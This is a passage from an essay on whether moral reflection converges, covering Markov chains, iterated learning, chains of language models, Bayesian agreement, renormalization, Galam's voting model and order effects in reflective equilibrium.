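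In the long run she is opposed to eating meat 75% of the time, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. After ten years the probability that she is opposed is 75.2% if she started out opposed and 74.5% if she started out in favour. The difference between these probabilities shrinks by 40% each year.

Suppose two people start with opposite views and follow the same chain independently. Every year there is some chance that they reach the same view, and from then on the probabilities of their future views are identical, wherever they started. The probability that they have never agreed falls towards zero over time, and so does the influence of the starting point.

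The probabilities converge, but neither Ruth nor anyone else settles on a view. If a thousand people follow the chain for a long time, about 750 will oppose eating meat in any given year, and two picked at random will disagree more than a third of the time.

The starting state of a chain with finitely many states stops mattering in the long run if the chain can get from every state to every other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. According to *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), the most common obstacle is a "sink", a state or set of states that the chain can enter but never leave. A chain with several sinks ends up in one of them, and the starting state affects which one. The fixed points in the reflective-equilibrium model are sinks in this sense.

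Real convictions can come close to being sinks. Ruth's sister regards doubt about a moral rule as weakness, which protects her conviction, and some communities expel members who ask the wrong questions. Perhaps no human conviction is completely secure, in which case the theorem applies, but the starting point's influence may still take a very long time to fade. If the chance of changing one's mind is one in a thousand per year in either direction, that influence takes about 350 years to fall by half.

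If Ruth's state includes everything she remembers, she can never return to an earlier state, so the theorem for finite chains doesn't apply. Her opinion about meat might still become independent of her first opinion, but we would need another argument to show it.

### Learners who learn from learners

Griffiths and Kalish used Markov chains to study how languages change as one generation teaches the next. In their model, called iterated learning, the first learner hears some sentences, guesses which language they come from, and produces new sentences in that language. The second learner hears only those new sentences and does the same, and so on. The learners are Bayesian and share the same prior, which gives each possible language a probability before they hear anything. Each learner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after hearing her sentences, then guesses a language by picking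 one at random according to the updated probabilities.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in a chain where each learner learns from the one before, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. If one learner's language is distributed as the prior, her sentences have the probabilities that the next learner expects before hearing any. Updating a prior on data with the expected probabilities gives back the prior on average, so the next learner's language is distributed as the prior too. The prior is therefore a fixed point of the distribution over languages, although the language itself can still change from one learner to the next. If the chain has no sinks or cycles, every starting point leads to this distribution. The first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

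In one of their examples, two languages each have a single word, which speakers use for some objects and not for others. The languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language 60%. By their formulas, the second learner speaks the first language with probability 76% if the first learner did and 36% if she didn't. This difference shrinks to about 40% of its size with each generation, so after five it is about one percentage point. The first learner's language stops mattering because the lessons are ambiguous or contain errors. If the languages disagreed about every object and nobody made mistakes, each language would be a sink, and all later learners would speak the first learner's language.

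If learners choose the most probable language instead of picking at random, the first language in the same example ends up with about 95% of speakers instead of 60%. Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same result, because the final share now depends on how much the languages overlap and how often speakers make mistakes. If moral learning works like this, a very slight shared leaning could produce an almost universal moral view, and we could infer little about the strength of the leaning from the view's popularity.

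Psychologists tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates. Each student saw bars of different widths and had to learn which height went with which width. After 50 practice trials with feedback, the student answered 50 more without it. Those answers became the practice material for the next student, who didn't know where they had come from. There were 32 chains of nine students. In a quarter of the chains, the first student learned a rule in which height rose with width. The others began with a falling rule, a U-shaped rule or random pairs.

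Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with the rising rule, which earlier experiments had shown is the easiest for people to learn. They took only one to four generations to get there, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Three chains ended with the falling rule, two of which had started with it, and one had not settled by the ninth student. A prior that gives some weight to falling rules would produce this result, but so would a sink, and nine generations are too few to tell which.

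A chain can also run within one person. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, used a person's answer on one trial to generate the next problem for the same person or for someone else. The same-person version is closer to someone who reflects alone and works from conclusions she reached earlier. Related experiments have covered many subjects, and *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) lists the moral categories of words among them, along with the names of colours and variations in faces. Such work can measure a bias that people share, but it doesn't track how an actual moral view changes along chains that begin from opposed starting points.

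Parents do pass norms to children through examples and corrections, and children have to guess the norm behind them. But much else in moral life differs from the model:

- The proof requires every learner to have the same prior. Griffiths and Kalish interpret a prior as everything that makes an idea easy or hard to adopt, including what the learner has picked up in other areas of life. People from different cultures may therefore have different priors, and a tradition that teaches its members what to find plausible passes on part of its starting point in that way.
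- Learners in the model hear only from the person before them. Later generations of a religion can read its founding texts for themselves, which works like the pull towards an original view in the earlier example.
- People see what happens when they follow a norm. If learners also receive information from the world that the lessons are about, the result reflects the structure of the world as well as the prior.

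How faithfully people teach one another matters too. In the simulations of *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), learners who passed on their beliefs almost perfectly improved their estimates of a true probability over many generations instead of falling back on their prior. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), chains of learners that get no new evidence after the first learner can preserve the first lesson indefinitely only if the update rule changes over time.

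When a chain does settle on the prior, the agreement shows only that the learners share a bias. Someone who thinks a person's idealized values are the ones that suit her nature might welcome this, but someone who thinks moral questions have right answers would need a reason to expect the shared bias to lead to those answers.

### Chains of language models

Language models make long chains easy to run. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave 20 human-written texts to six models, which had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each output became the next input, for 50 generations. Perez and colleagues measured how rude, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

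They fitted a straight line to each property, final value = I + s × initial value, where the slope s is how much of the initial difference between texts survives. They called 1 − s the attractor's strength and I/(1 − s) its position. Every combination of model, task and property had a slope small enough for the process to converge. Rudeness quickly fell almost to zero and had stronger attractors than the other properties. Looser instructions also gave stronger attractors, with "continue" strongest and "rephrase" weakest.

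A straight line can have only one attractor, so this method would miss a second. That may matter because the positivity scores of texts from two of the Llama models ended up in two clusters.

More recent chains have used other material. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes models repeatedly translating documents through a series of languages and back. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) surveys earlier work that includes chains about invented languages and cooperation. Of these subjects, cooperation is the closest to morality.

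Three recent experiments had moral or value content, but none started chains from opposed moral views. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a model to correct its own answers, and its performance levelled off after several rounds. They attribute this to the repeated instruction, which they say activates moral concepts in the model and reduces its uncertainty. In the terms used above, the instruction supplies m, the view towards which every round moves the answer. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a constant instruction, and a different instruction might have moved the answers towards a different view.

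In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. A model could test each new version in conversation, adopt it, leave a message for its successor and decide when to stop. Across 54 runs, two Claude models always stopped on their own, while GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions. Each version typically replaced about 30% of the words, but the core values stated in the prompts, such as honesty, stayed the same.

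All 54 runs started from an empty prompt, so they can't show whether the influence of the starting point fades. The shared values probably come from the models' earlier training. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people different starting values, taken from the World Values Survey, and had them talk to one another. By a strict criterion, only 1.9% of those run on GPT-4o changed their position, and the highest figure for any model was 6.4%. Starting values thus seem to have lasted, but change was measured from each simulated person's first two conversations, so the figures would miss any earlier change. Some change did occur, because value combinations that were rare among the assigned profiles became more common in the final ones for every model.

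### Shared evidence

People who start with different beliefs may also come to agree because they see the same evidence. Suppose that Ruth is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder and her sister is 10% confident. Both accept that a study will find deterrence 70% of the time if it exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. They read 20 studies, of which 14 find it. Bayes' rule multiplies each sister's odds by (7/3)⁸, or about 880, so Ruth ends up above 99.9% and her sister at 99%. If her sister had started at exactly zero, she would have stayed there, since zero times 880 is zero.

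David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it, two people watch the same endless stream of data. If the first person gives some probability to every event that the second thinks possible, the second is certain in advance that their predictions about the whole future of the stream will converge. If the condition also holds the other way round, both are certain of it. In Parmigiani's summary (*The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, 2012), rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they share enough data.

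The sisters agreed about how to read a study. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that people can fail to reach agreement if they are even slightly unsure how to read the evidence. Suppose that both sisters start at 50% and are almost certain that studies find deterrence 70% of the time if it exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. But Ruth thinks there is a 1.5% chance that the rate is 60% if deterrence exists, because the studies are weaker than people suppose, and a 0.5% chance that it is 60% if deterrence doesn't exist, because researchers are biased. Her sister has these two probabilities the other way round.

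After thousands of studies, 60% have found deterrence. Both sisters now rule out 70% and 30%, leaving only their explanations of the surprise. Ruth's confidence is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 75%, and her sister's is 25%. Further studies at the same rate don't change these figures. Making all the small chances a thousand times smaller doesn't change them either, because only their ratio matters.

The sisters agree about the next study: both give it a 60% chance of finding deterrence. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers predictions of this kind, so it still holds. The sisters disagree about the fact behind the studies, which neither observes directly. In this example the disagreement depends on a result that both had thought very unlikely. Acemoglu and colleagues work out when a little uncertainty has such a large effect and when it doesn't.

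Moral disputes often involve evidence that people don't know how to interpret, such as history, personal testimony and studies by researchers with political views. People also choose much of their evidence. Someone whose meta-level values include avoiding opposing arguments won't see the same stream of evidence as her opponents, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Even under ideal conditions, these results apply only to beliefs. If Ruth supports the death penalty only because she thinks it saves lives, evidence about deterrence could change her mind. If her sister opposes it because she thinks the state must never kill a prisoner, she can accept every finding about deterrence and still oppose the death penalty. Shared evidence can settle the factual part of their dispute, just as learning one fact would correct Yudkowsky's Fred, who asked for the wrong box. How much moral disagreement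 is factual in this sense is in dispute.

Even if moral intuitions are evidence about moral truths, people who share many intuitions may still disagree, because they can differ about how reliable intuitions are. They can't settle this by checking intuitions against moral truths, because nobody can observe moral truths in any other way. If one person thinks that disgust at a practice reveals something wrong with it and another thinks that disgust is only a bias, they can feel the same disgust in every case and still reach opposite conclusions.

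## Renormalization and universality, and how far they apply to values

Some of the update rules in the last section erase the starting point and others preserve it. Physicists have studied processes that combine the two, where each repetition shrinks most of the differences between two systems and magnifies a few. Renormalization is a method for working out which differences will shrink and which will grow. If moral reflection resembled these processes, people from very different cultures could end up with much the same values, and we could say which of their present differences might prevent it.

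### Why boiling water resembles a magnet

*Explaining Universality*, by the philosopher Jingyi Wu (2021), starts with boiling water. At ordinary pressure, liquid water is much denser than steam. As temperature and pressure rise together, the two densities approach each other until they become equal at water's critical point, 647 kelvin and about 218 times atmospheric pressure. Magnets also have a critical point, since their magnetization weakens as they warm and vanishes at a critical temperature.

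Both quantities vanish in almost exactly the same way, according to evidence the physicist Michael Fisher reviewed in a 1998 article. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. In simple fluids, the density difference shrinks roughly as t^(1/3). In a 1962 experiment on the magnetic crystal manganese fluoride, the magnetization of each of its two interlocking sets of atoms shrank as t^0.335. In both materials, moving eight times closer to the critical temperature cuts the quantity by about half.

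Physicists call this agreement universality, and a universality class is a set of systems that share such behaviour. Water and manganese fluoride still differ in most ways, including their critical temperatures. They share only the way their properties change near those temperatures.

### Zooming out step by step

Kenneth Wilson explained universality in 1971, building on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. As an example, we can model a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. We replace each three-by-three block with a single tiny magnet that points the way most of the nine did. The new grid is coarser, so we shrink it until the spacing is the same as before, then repeat the process.

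Physicists call the first part of each round coarse-graining and the second part rescaling. The magnet is described by a list of numbers that includes the temperature and how strongly tiny magnets at various distances influence one another. Each round turns this list into a new one for the coarser grid, while the magnet itself stays the same. Renormalization is therefore an update rule whose states are descriptions.

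Each round makes the picture look more random if the magnet is hot and more uniform if it is cold. At the critical temperature, the mixture of large and small patches soon stops changing from round to round, so the description has reached a fixed point.

Near a fixed point, we can split a small departure from it into separate directions. Each round multiplies the departure in each direction by a fixed number, that direction's eigenvalue. If a description departs by 0.01 in each of two directions, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, then after six rounds the departures are about 0.11 and 0.00016. A direction is relevant if its eigenvalue is above 1, irrelevant if below 1, and marginal if exactly 1.

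The temperature's distance from its critical value is a relevant direction, so if a magnet is slightly warmer or cooler than the critical temperature, its description moves away from the fixed point. The arrangement of the atoms usually lies in irrelevant directions. Systems that differ only in irrelevant directions end up with the same description, so a universality class is a basin of attraction in the space of descriptions. Similar reasoning explains why many different systems become chaotic at the same rate, which Feigenbaum's constants describe.

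Eigenvalues are a better guide than impressions to which differences matter. Fisher gives the example of the weak long-range force between the tiny magnets in iron. Theorists suspected it should affect the critical behaviour, but experiments showed no sign of this. Renormalization showed that the force is always relevant, and that it moves iron to a universality class whose exponents are almost indistinguishable from those of the class without it.

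### The central limit theorem as a fixed point

The sum of many independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution is approximately normal (a bell curve), whatever that distribution is, as long as its variance is finite. This result, the central limit theorem, is the simplest case of universality. Jona-Lasinio derives it by renormalization in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*.

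Take two independent numbers from the same distribution, add them and divide the sum by √2. Adding is the coarse-graining step, since it replaces two numbers with one, and dividing is the rescaling step. Then do the same with two of the resulting numbers. After n rounds, each number combines 2^n of the original ones.

One example starts with an exponential distribution, which describes things such as the waiting time until the next phone call. It is lopsided, with many short waits and a few long ones, and its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is 2. Its excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier its tails are than a normal distribution's, is 6. Both are zero for a normal distribution.

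| Doublings | Numbers in the sum | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Each round divides the skewness by √2 and the excess kurtosis by 2. Jona-Lasinio calculates the eigenvalues at the normal distribution as 2^(1 − k/2), where k = 1 corresponds to the mean, k = 2 to the variance, k = 3 to the skewness and k = 4 to the excess kurtosis. The directions from k = 3 onwards are irrelevant because their eigenvalues are below 1, so every finer detail of the distribution's shape fades.

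The mean is relevant and grows by a factor of √2 each round, so we have to subtract it at the start to reach the fixed point. The variance is marginal and keeps its original value, and we can set it to 1 by choosing suitable units. Averaging doesn't remove either of these differences between distributions.

The result also depends on dividing by √2. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues work out the effect of other divisors in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010). A smaller divisor makes the variance grow without limit, and a larger one shrinks it to zero. Dividing by 2, which is ordinary averaging, preserves the mean and halves the variance each round, until only the mean is left. So the choice of divisor determines which features of the original numbers survive.

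Some distributions never become normal. In the Cauchy distribution, extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite, and the average of a thousand numbers drawn from it is spread out as widely as a single one. Calvo and colleagues show that heavy-tailed distributions of this kind have their own fixed points, the Lévy distributions, each with its own basin of attraction.

Dependence between the numbers can also change the outcome. Jona-Lasinio describes a model in which numbers form pairs, pairs form fours and so on, and the members of each group tend to have the same sign. If the constant that controls how quickly this tendency fades in larger groups is 1.5, his formulas still give a normal distribution when the tendency has strength 0.1, with 2.5 times the variance of independent numbers. At a strength of 1/6 the variance becomes infinite, and dividing by √2 no longer works. *Law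 without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that at this critical point the numbers need a different rescaling and may settle on a distribution that isn't normal.

### Majority votes in groups of three

In *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* (2005), the physicist Serge Galam turned the majority rule for blocks into a model of voting. Each member of an organization supports policy A or policy B. The members form random groups of three, and each group elects a representative who supports its majority's policy. The representatives then do the same, and so on up to a president.

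If a proportion p supports A, a group has three A supporters with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). The proportion at the next level is the sum of these:

p' = 3p² − 2p³

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If 45% of the members support A, the share of A supporters on successive levels is 42%, 39%, 34%, 26%, 17%, 8%, 2% and 0%.

At 1/2 the eigenvalue is 1.5, so a small departure from an even split grows by about half in each round. If A starts with 49%, its share falls to 45% in four rounds and then follows practically the same path as before. Every starting share below one half ends at 0, and every one above it ends at 1. A person who saw only the top of a tall hierarchy could tell which policy had the larger share of the members, but not whether that share was 51% or 90%.

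The same formula describes a debate without elections. *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited* (2013) describes how people meet in small groups, adopt their group's majority opinion, and then form new groups. In this version, if 45% of a large population holds an opinion at the start, hardly anyone holds it after eight rounds.

In a small organization, the majority doesn't always win. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, compares two hierarchies in which 40% of the members support A. With three levels of voting and 27 voters at the bottom, the president supports A in one case out of five. With six levels and 729 voters, the president almost never does.

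The rule for ties strongly affects the outcome. Suppose people vote in groups of four and a two-two split counts as a vote for the existing policy. The unstable point then moves from 50% to about 77%. If 70% of the members want change, support for change falls to 57% after two rounds and to nearly zero after six. Supporters of the existing policy need only about 23% of the members to keep it.

Groups can also break ties without any formal rule. Two papers study Galam's model with a shared prejudice that decides every tie. According to *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025), this prejudice can let an opinion that starts in the minority win through repeated open-minded discussion. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the process as the amplification of "small meaningless biases". A prejudice that affects only evenly divided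 groups can thus determine what the whole population believes.

Galam credits his models with several successful political predictions, including the French rejection of the European constitution in 2005. But a few election results are weak evidence that people adopt the majority opinion of each group they talk to, and many people with firm moral convictions clearly don't. The model is more useful as an example of how repeatedly pooling opinions could erase nearly everything about a population's starting views and exaggerate the rest.

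### What coarse-graining would mean in moral thought

The most natural candidate for coarse-graining in one person's reflection is replacing many judgments with a principle. Ruth's principle about promises sums up her judgments about the lunch, the zoo and many other cases. She could then treat her principles about promises, lies and theft as instances of a more general principle about trust.

In a magnet, neighbouring atoms are grouped into the same block because they influence each other most. Whether two moral cases are neighbours depends on what one thinks is morally important. Ruth groups the missed lunch with the cancelled trip to the zoo because both are broken promises. Someone who cares mainly about consequences would group the missed lunch with other roadside rescues and would arrive at different principles.

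Principles also change the judgments they summarize. When physicists coarse-grain a magnet, they choose the new description so that it gives the same large-scale predictions as the old one. Ruth, by contrast, reversed her judgment about the zoo because of her principle.

The other candidate is to pool people, as Galam does. This is closer to physics, because a population consists of many similar parts. But it yields a verdict for the group, which may not match what any member would think after reflecting.

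The results can also depend on how finely one describes people's views. Camargo (2026), in *Network-Normative Belief Updating in High-Dimensional Ideological Space*, used answers from 1,194 people who rated their agreement with ten policy statements twice, about two days apart. Camargo divided each rating scale into equal bins, so that each person's ten answers fell in one cell of a grid, and asked how often people's second answers fell in a cell that somebody had occupied the first time.

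With two bins per issue, 93% of people landed in such a cell, but 69% would have done so if everyone had answered at random. With five bins, 38% did. With three bins, 73% did, against 2% for random answers. Much of that 73% came from people staying close to where they had been, since the share would have been only about six points lower if each person had taken at most one small random step. Camargo concludes that common combinations of views do attract people, but that the strength of the attraction depends on the representation. Two days is too short to show where anyone's values settle, but the study does show that attractors can appear in coarse data partly because the data are coarse.

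It is also unclear what to rescale. Suppose we score how strongly each person opposes a practice and repeatedly pool people in pairs. If we average the scores, we lose the disagreement and keep only the population's mean. If we add the scores and divide by √2, we preserve the amount of disagreement, but the mean grows without limit. A physicist chooses the rescaling that gives a fixed point and checks it against measurements. With values, the choice depends partly on whether one thinks the disagreement should count in the end, which is itself a moral question.

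### Which differences would be relevant

We can define relevant directions without coarse-graining. Any smooth update rule with a fixed point has eigenvalues there, so we can ask which small differences between people grow as they reflect and which shrink.

In the models so far, differences in procedure have often mattered more than differences in opinion. Galam's tie rule moves the border between two basins, and in the reflective-equilibrium model Ruth and her sister diverged only because their weights differed. Meta-level values therefore seem a likely place to find relevant directions, although some differences in procedure do not matter.

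*Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model* (2026) gives a good example of both. In its model, a group's founders are all of one type, while applicants are split evenly between that type and another. Two members judge each applicant, and both must approve. Members approve of their own type and reject the other, but each makes a mistake with a fixed probability.

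If judges make mistakes with a probability of 10%, the founders' type makes up about 98% of the group once it is very large. If the probability is above 25%, the founders' type falls towards half. These results are the same whether the group picks its judges at random or favours members who have judged often before, who are mostly early members. The choice affects only how quickly the group reaches these proportions, so the two rules belong to the same universality class. If a single founder judges every applicant, however, the composition of the group has no influence on who joins next. There is then no threshold, and 90% of the group ends up being of the founder's type when the probability of a mistake is 10%.

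Few people would have guessed from a description of the three rules that two are equivalent and the third is not. Finding this out takes a calculation, which nobody has done for real moral reflection. It would require either a realistic update rule or long records of people who started out with known, small differences.

Physicists have reason to expect few relevant directions in a magnet because it has a vast number of parts that mostly influence their neighbours, and averaging over large blocks cancels out most of the details of their interactions. One person's moral reflection involves far fewer parts, and any judgment may bear on any other. Populations are large, but people influence one another, and strong dependence led to new fixed points in Jona-Lasinio's model. So although the theory's terms apply to moral reflection, the theory gives little reason to expect that most moral differences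 are irrelevant.

### Scale and time

Renormalization changes the description of a system, not the system itself. A magnet is the same whether a physicist describes its atoms or its blocks, and it doesn't move towards the fixed point over time. Reflection, however, changes Ruth herself, and she acts differently afterwards. Even if very different people looked alike in a coarse enough description, that wouldn't mean they were becoming more alike.

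Galam points out a similar limit to his own analogy. He writes that renormalizing a physical system doesn't modify it, whereas in his model the hierarchy is the system, so an organization with seven levels has different presidents from one with three.

In some systems, however, the passage of time has the same effect as zooming out. If we put a drop of dye in a long, thin tube of still water, the dye spreads, and after a long time its concentration along the tube follows a bell curve whatever the drop looked like at first. The curve keeps getting wider, but if we shrink the picture at the right rate as time passes, it settles into a fixed shape. The amount of dye never changes, but the details of the original drop disappear.

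*Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems* (Okumura, 2026) applies this approach to a range of equations, including ones for fluid surfaces and the spread of biological populations. The method shows which terms in an equation stop mattering, and so which equations have the same long-run behaviour. Okumura says that most of the universality classes it identifies are predictions that still need testing. In the model of the growing group, too, the number of members measures both time and the scale of the description.

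So the analogy could still hold even though reflection takes time. But each of these models has an explicit equation and a quantity, such as the width of the dye cloud or the size of the group, that determines how much to rescale at each moment. Moral reflection has no agreed equation, and we don't know what quantity, if any, would determine the rescaling.

### What universality explains

Philosophers of physics disagree about whether universality requires infinite systems. A finite magnet has no sharp critical point. According to Wu, Robert Batterman argues that infinite systems are essential to explaining universality, because only their descriptions flow all the way to the critical fixed point. Jeremy Butterfield and John Norton think large finite systems are enough. Wu agrees and argues that a system's class depends on whether its description comes close enough to the fixed point for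 the eigenvalues to govern what happens next. Under reasonable conditions, a finite system can do this.

Idealized values raise the same problem, since nobody can reflect for ever. Norton illustrates it with a ball of radius 1. If we stretch the ball into a longer and longer capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If we stretch it into a longer and longer ellipsoid instead, its shape still approaches an infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches about 2.36. The infinite cylinder's ratio is therefore wrong even for extremely long ellipsoids.

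In the same way, the values Ruth would approach by reflecting for ten years, then a hundred, then a thousand might differ from those of an imaginary person who had finished reflecting on everything. Anyone who defines her idealized values as that person's values needs a reason to think the two sets of values agree. If Wu is right, an account based on long but finite reflection may work just as well, provided the reflection brings her close enough to a fixed point for us to see which basin she is in.

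Batterman and Alexander Reutlinger hold that renormalization explains universality without citing causes, by showing that the details of each system make no difference. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, replies that they haven't shown the explanation to be noncausal. Her example of a noncausal explanation is that a father can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 3 doesn't divide 23, whatever the strawberries are like. She argues that the case for treating renormalization the same way is weak, because its mathematics may still represent what causes the behaviour of real materials.

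The difference would matter if people did converge. Suppose every culture came to condemn slavery after long reflection. If this followed from the mathematics of almost any process of reflection, we should expect thinking beings very unlike us to condemn it too. If it came from causes humans share, such as a common psychology, we could expect it only of beings affected by the same causes.

Neither explanation involves moral truth. As in the case of the learners who share a bias, someone who believes in moral truth would need a further reason to think that people came to condemn slavery because it is wrong.

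Universality in physics is also a much weaker kind of similarity than agreement about values. Water and manganese fluoride share a critical exponent but remain different substances. Similarly, two cultures in the same universality class might share only a pattern, such as how quickly disagreement fades as people talk, while valuing quite different things. For them to come to share values, their states would have to reach the same attractor. The reflective-equilibrium simulations give no support for that, since even a small set of sentences typically had 22 end states.

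### If different starts led to one end state

If the analogy held in its strong form and people's differences were nearly all irrelevant, an AI that acted on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition could begin with a rough picture of what people value now. Most mistakes in the picture would shrink as the AI extrapolated people's reflection, and AIs with different data about people would reach the same end state.

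This resembles the requirement for a concept to be a natural abstraction. The AI researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds would form the same high-level concepts by studying different parts of the world. For example, someone who has seen only oaks and someone who has seen only pines both arrive at the concept of a tree. If humanity's idealized values were a natural abstraction, people who studied different samples of human behaviour would form the same idea of them. AI safety researchers have so far used renormalization for another purpose, interpreting the inner workings of neural networks, as *Renormalization Redux* describes.

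The hypothesis is about what observers can learn, so it could be true of an end state that only some people would reach. Everyone might agree on what Ruth's idealized values are and that her sister's are different. For one end state to represent all of humanity, everyone would also have to be in its basin of attraction. The related robust values hypothesis is about whether distorted values would correct themselves.

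Even a single relevant direction could make the AI's prediction wrong. Suppose that moral debate followed Galam's rule with groups of three, and that the AI surveyed 1,000 people about some practice, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If 40% of the population approved of the practice, the AI would predict the right outcome from almost any sample. If 49% approved, it could easily find 51% in its sample and predict the wrong outcome. More accurate data about anything other than the approval rate wouldn't prevent this error.

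Fisher notes that one generally can't run renormalization backwards without ambiguity, because many fine-grained descriptions lead to the same coarse one. If reflection had this property, nobody could tell from the end state whether the process had taken people's original values into account. In Galam's model, for example, the top level shows no trace of the 45% who lose. An "irrelevant" difference, in the technical sense, is only one that shrinks, and people may still care about it a great deal.

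## Why the order of reflection can change the outcome

Two people who start with the same values and hear the same arguments can still end up disagreeing if they hear them in a different order. In the equation x(t+1) = F(x(t), input(t)), each new argument acts on a state that earlier arguments have already changed, so its effect can depend on what the person heard before. Her idealized values would then depend on the order in which we imagine her learning everything.

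### Two arguments that do not commute

Suppose Ruth is deciding how much a fish's pain matters. She gives it a weight of 0.4, where 0 means that it doesn't matter and 1 means that it matters as much as the same pain in a person. She is about to come across two things:

- A is a philosophical argument that moral status has no degrees, so a creature counts either fully or not at all. Ruth accepts it and rounds her weight to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
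- B is a study of how injured fish behave. It raises her weight by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1.

| Order | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, as with adding 0.1 and adding 0.2. A and B don't commute, because rounding discards information. If Ruth hears the argument first, her weight is rounded from 0.4 to 0, and the study then raises it from 0. The order matters most for people near the border. Someone who starts at 0.7 ends at 1 either way, and someone who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.2 or 0, depending on the order.

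Ordinary reflection includes steps like A. When a person adopts a principle and drops the judgments that don't fit it, the dropped judgments stop influencing what she decides next.

Ruth could go through the arguments again. If she is sensible, she won't let the same study raise her weight twice, so only A can still change it, taking it from 0.2 to 0 or leaving it at 1. This widens the gap between the two possible Ruths from 0.8 to 1, and both are now at fixed points. If she counted the study every time, the Ruth at 0.2 would alternate between 0 and 0.2 as she kept hearing A and B in turn, while the other Ruth stayed at 1. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises both possibilities for real people: they may have several equilibria that depend on the order of the arguments, or none, because their conclusions keep changing as they review arguments they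 have considered before.

Ruth would do better to return to 0.4, take in all the evidence, and only then decide whether fish count. Rounding, which discards information, would then come last, and she would end at 1. But she would need to know that no more evidence is coming. Suppose a later study lowers her weight by 0.2. If she has already rounded up to 1, she ends at 0.8, but if she has waited, her weight is back at 0.4 and she rounds it down to 0. People have to act on moral questions before they have heard all the evidence, so they can't always leave the rounding until last.

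### Bonevac's and McPherson's objections

The philosophers Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson both used this problem to criticize reflective equilibrium, Bonevac in "Reflection Without Equilibrium" (2004). According to Freivogel, they argue that the outcome depends on the path reflection takes, either because the order of adjustments matters or because several adjustments are permissible at the same step. Bonevac's case draws on belief revision theory, the formal study of how people should change a set of beliefs when something new conflicts with it.

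Such conflicts can make the order of reflection matter. Suppose Ruth hears three claims that all seem plausible to her: a hooked fish feels pain, it is wrong to cause pain for sport, and there is nothing wrong with angling for sport. Any two are consistent, but all three are not. If she accepts a new claim only if it fits with what she already believes, she will reject whichever claim she hears last. If she instead accepts every new claim and gives up the oldest one when they conflict, she will lose whichever she heard first.

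McPherson also cites Bonevac's point that updating procedures that don't depend on the path typically have other objectionable features. For example, if Ruth treats the three claims alike, she must either accept them all and contradict herself or accept none of them, although each seems plausible. She could avoid both outcomes if she found one claim less plausible than the others and always dropped it. But for the procedure to be independent of the path, her judgment of plausibility must not depend on what she heard earlier.

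McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, directs the objection at Rawls's reason for using the method. On McPherson's reading, Rawls wanted to find out which moral views a person would hold in wide reflective equilibrium. McPherson argues that there is probably no such set of views. If the outcome depends on the order in which the person considers the arguments, there are only facts about what she would believe after considering them in a particular order. He thinks it very plausible that the many possible orders would not lead to one ethical theory, or even to a group of similar ones.

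This argument relies on the fact that Rawls describes how a person would actually respond to arguments. Her psychological tendencies, including any tendency to be swayed by the order of arguments, therefore help determine where she ends up. The end states would also be hard to leave. McPherson points out that a reasonable argument alone could not persuade a person in wide reflective equilibrium to change her view, since she would already have considered it. Two Ruths who had heard every argument in different orders could therefore go on disagreeing, with no new arguments to offer each other.

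Freivogel's simulations don't test this objection, because his agents have all the arguments from the start, whereas McPherson is concerned with people who encounter them one after another.

A defender could require Ruth to revise her views reasonably, and add that a reasonable person isn't swayed by order. McPherson considers an amendment of this kind, which requires people to start from reasonable judgments and update them by reasonable methods. He grants that it excludes some absurd results, such as a stable conviction that pain doesn't matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday. But he objects that almost everyone already agrees that people should reason reasonably, and that they disagree about what this involves. In Ruth's case, dropping any one of the three claims looks reasonable.

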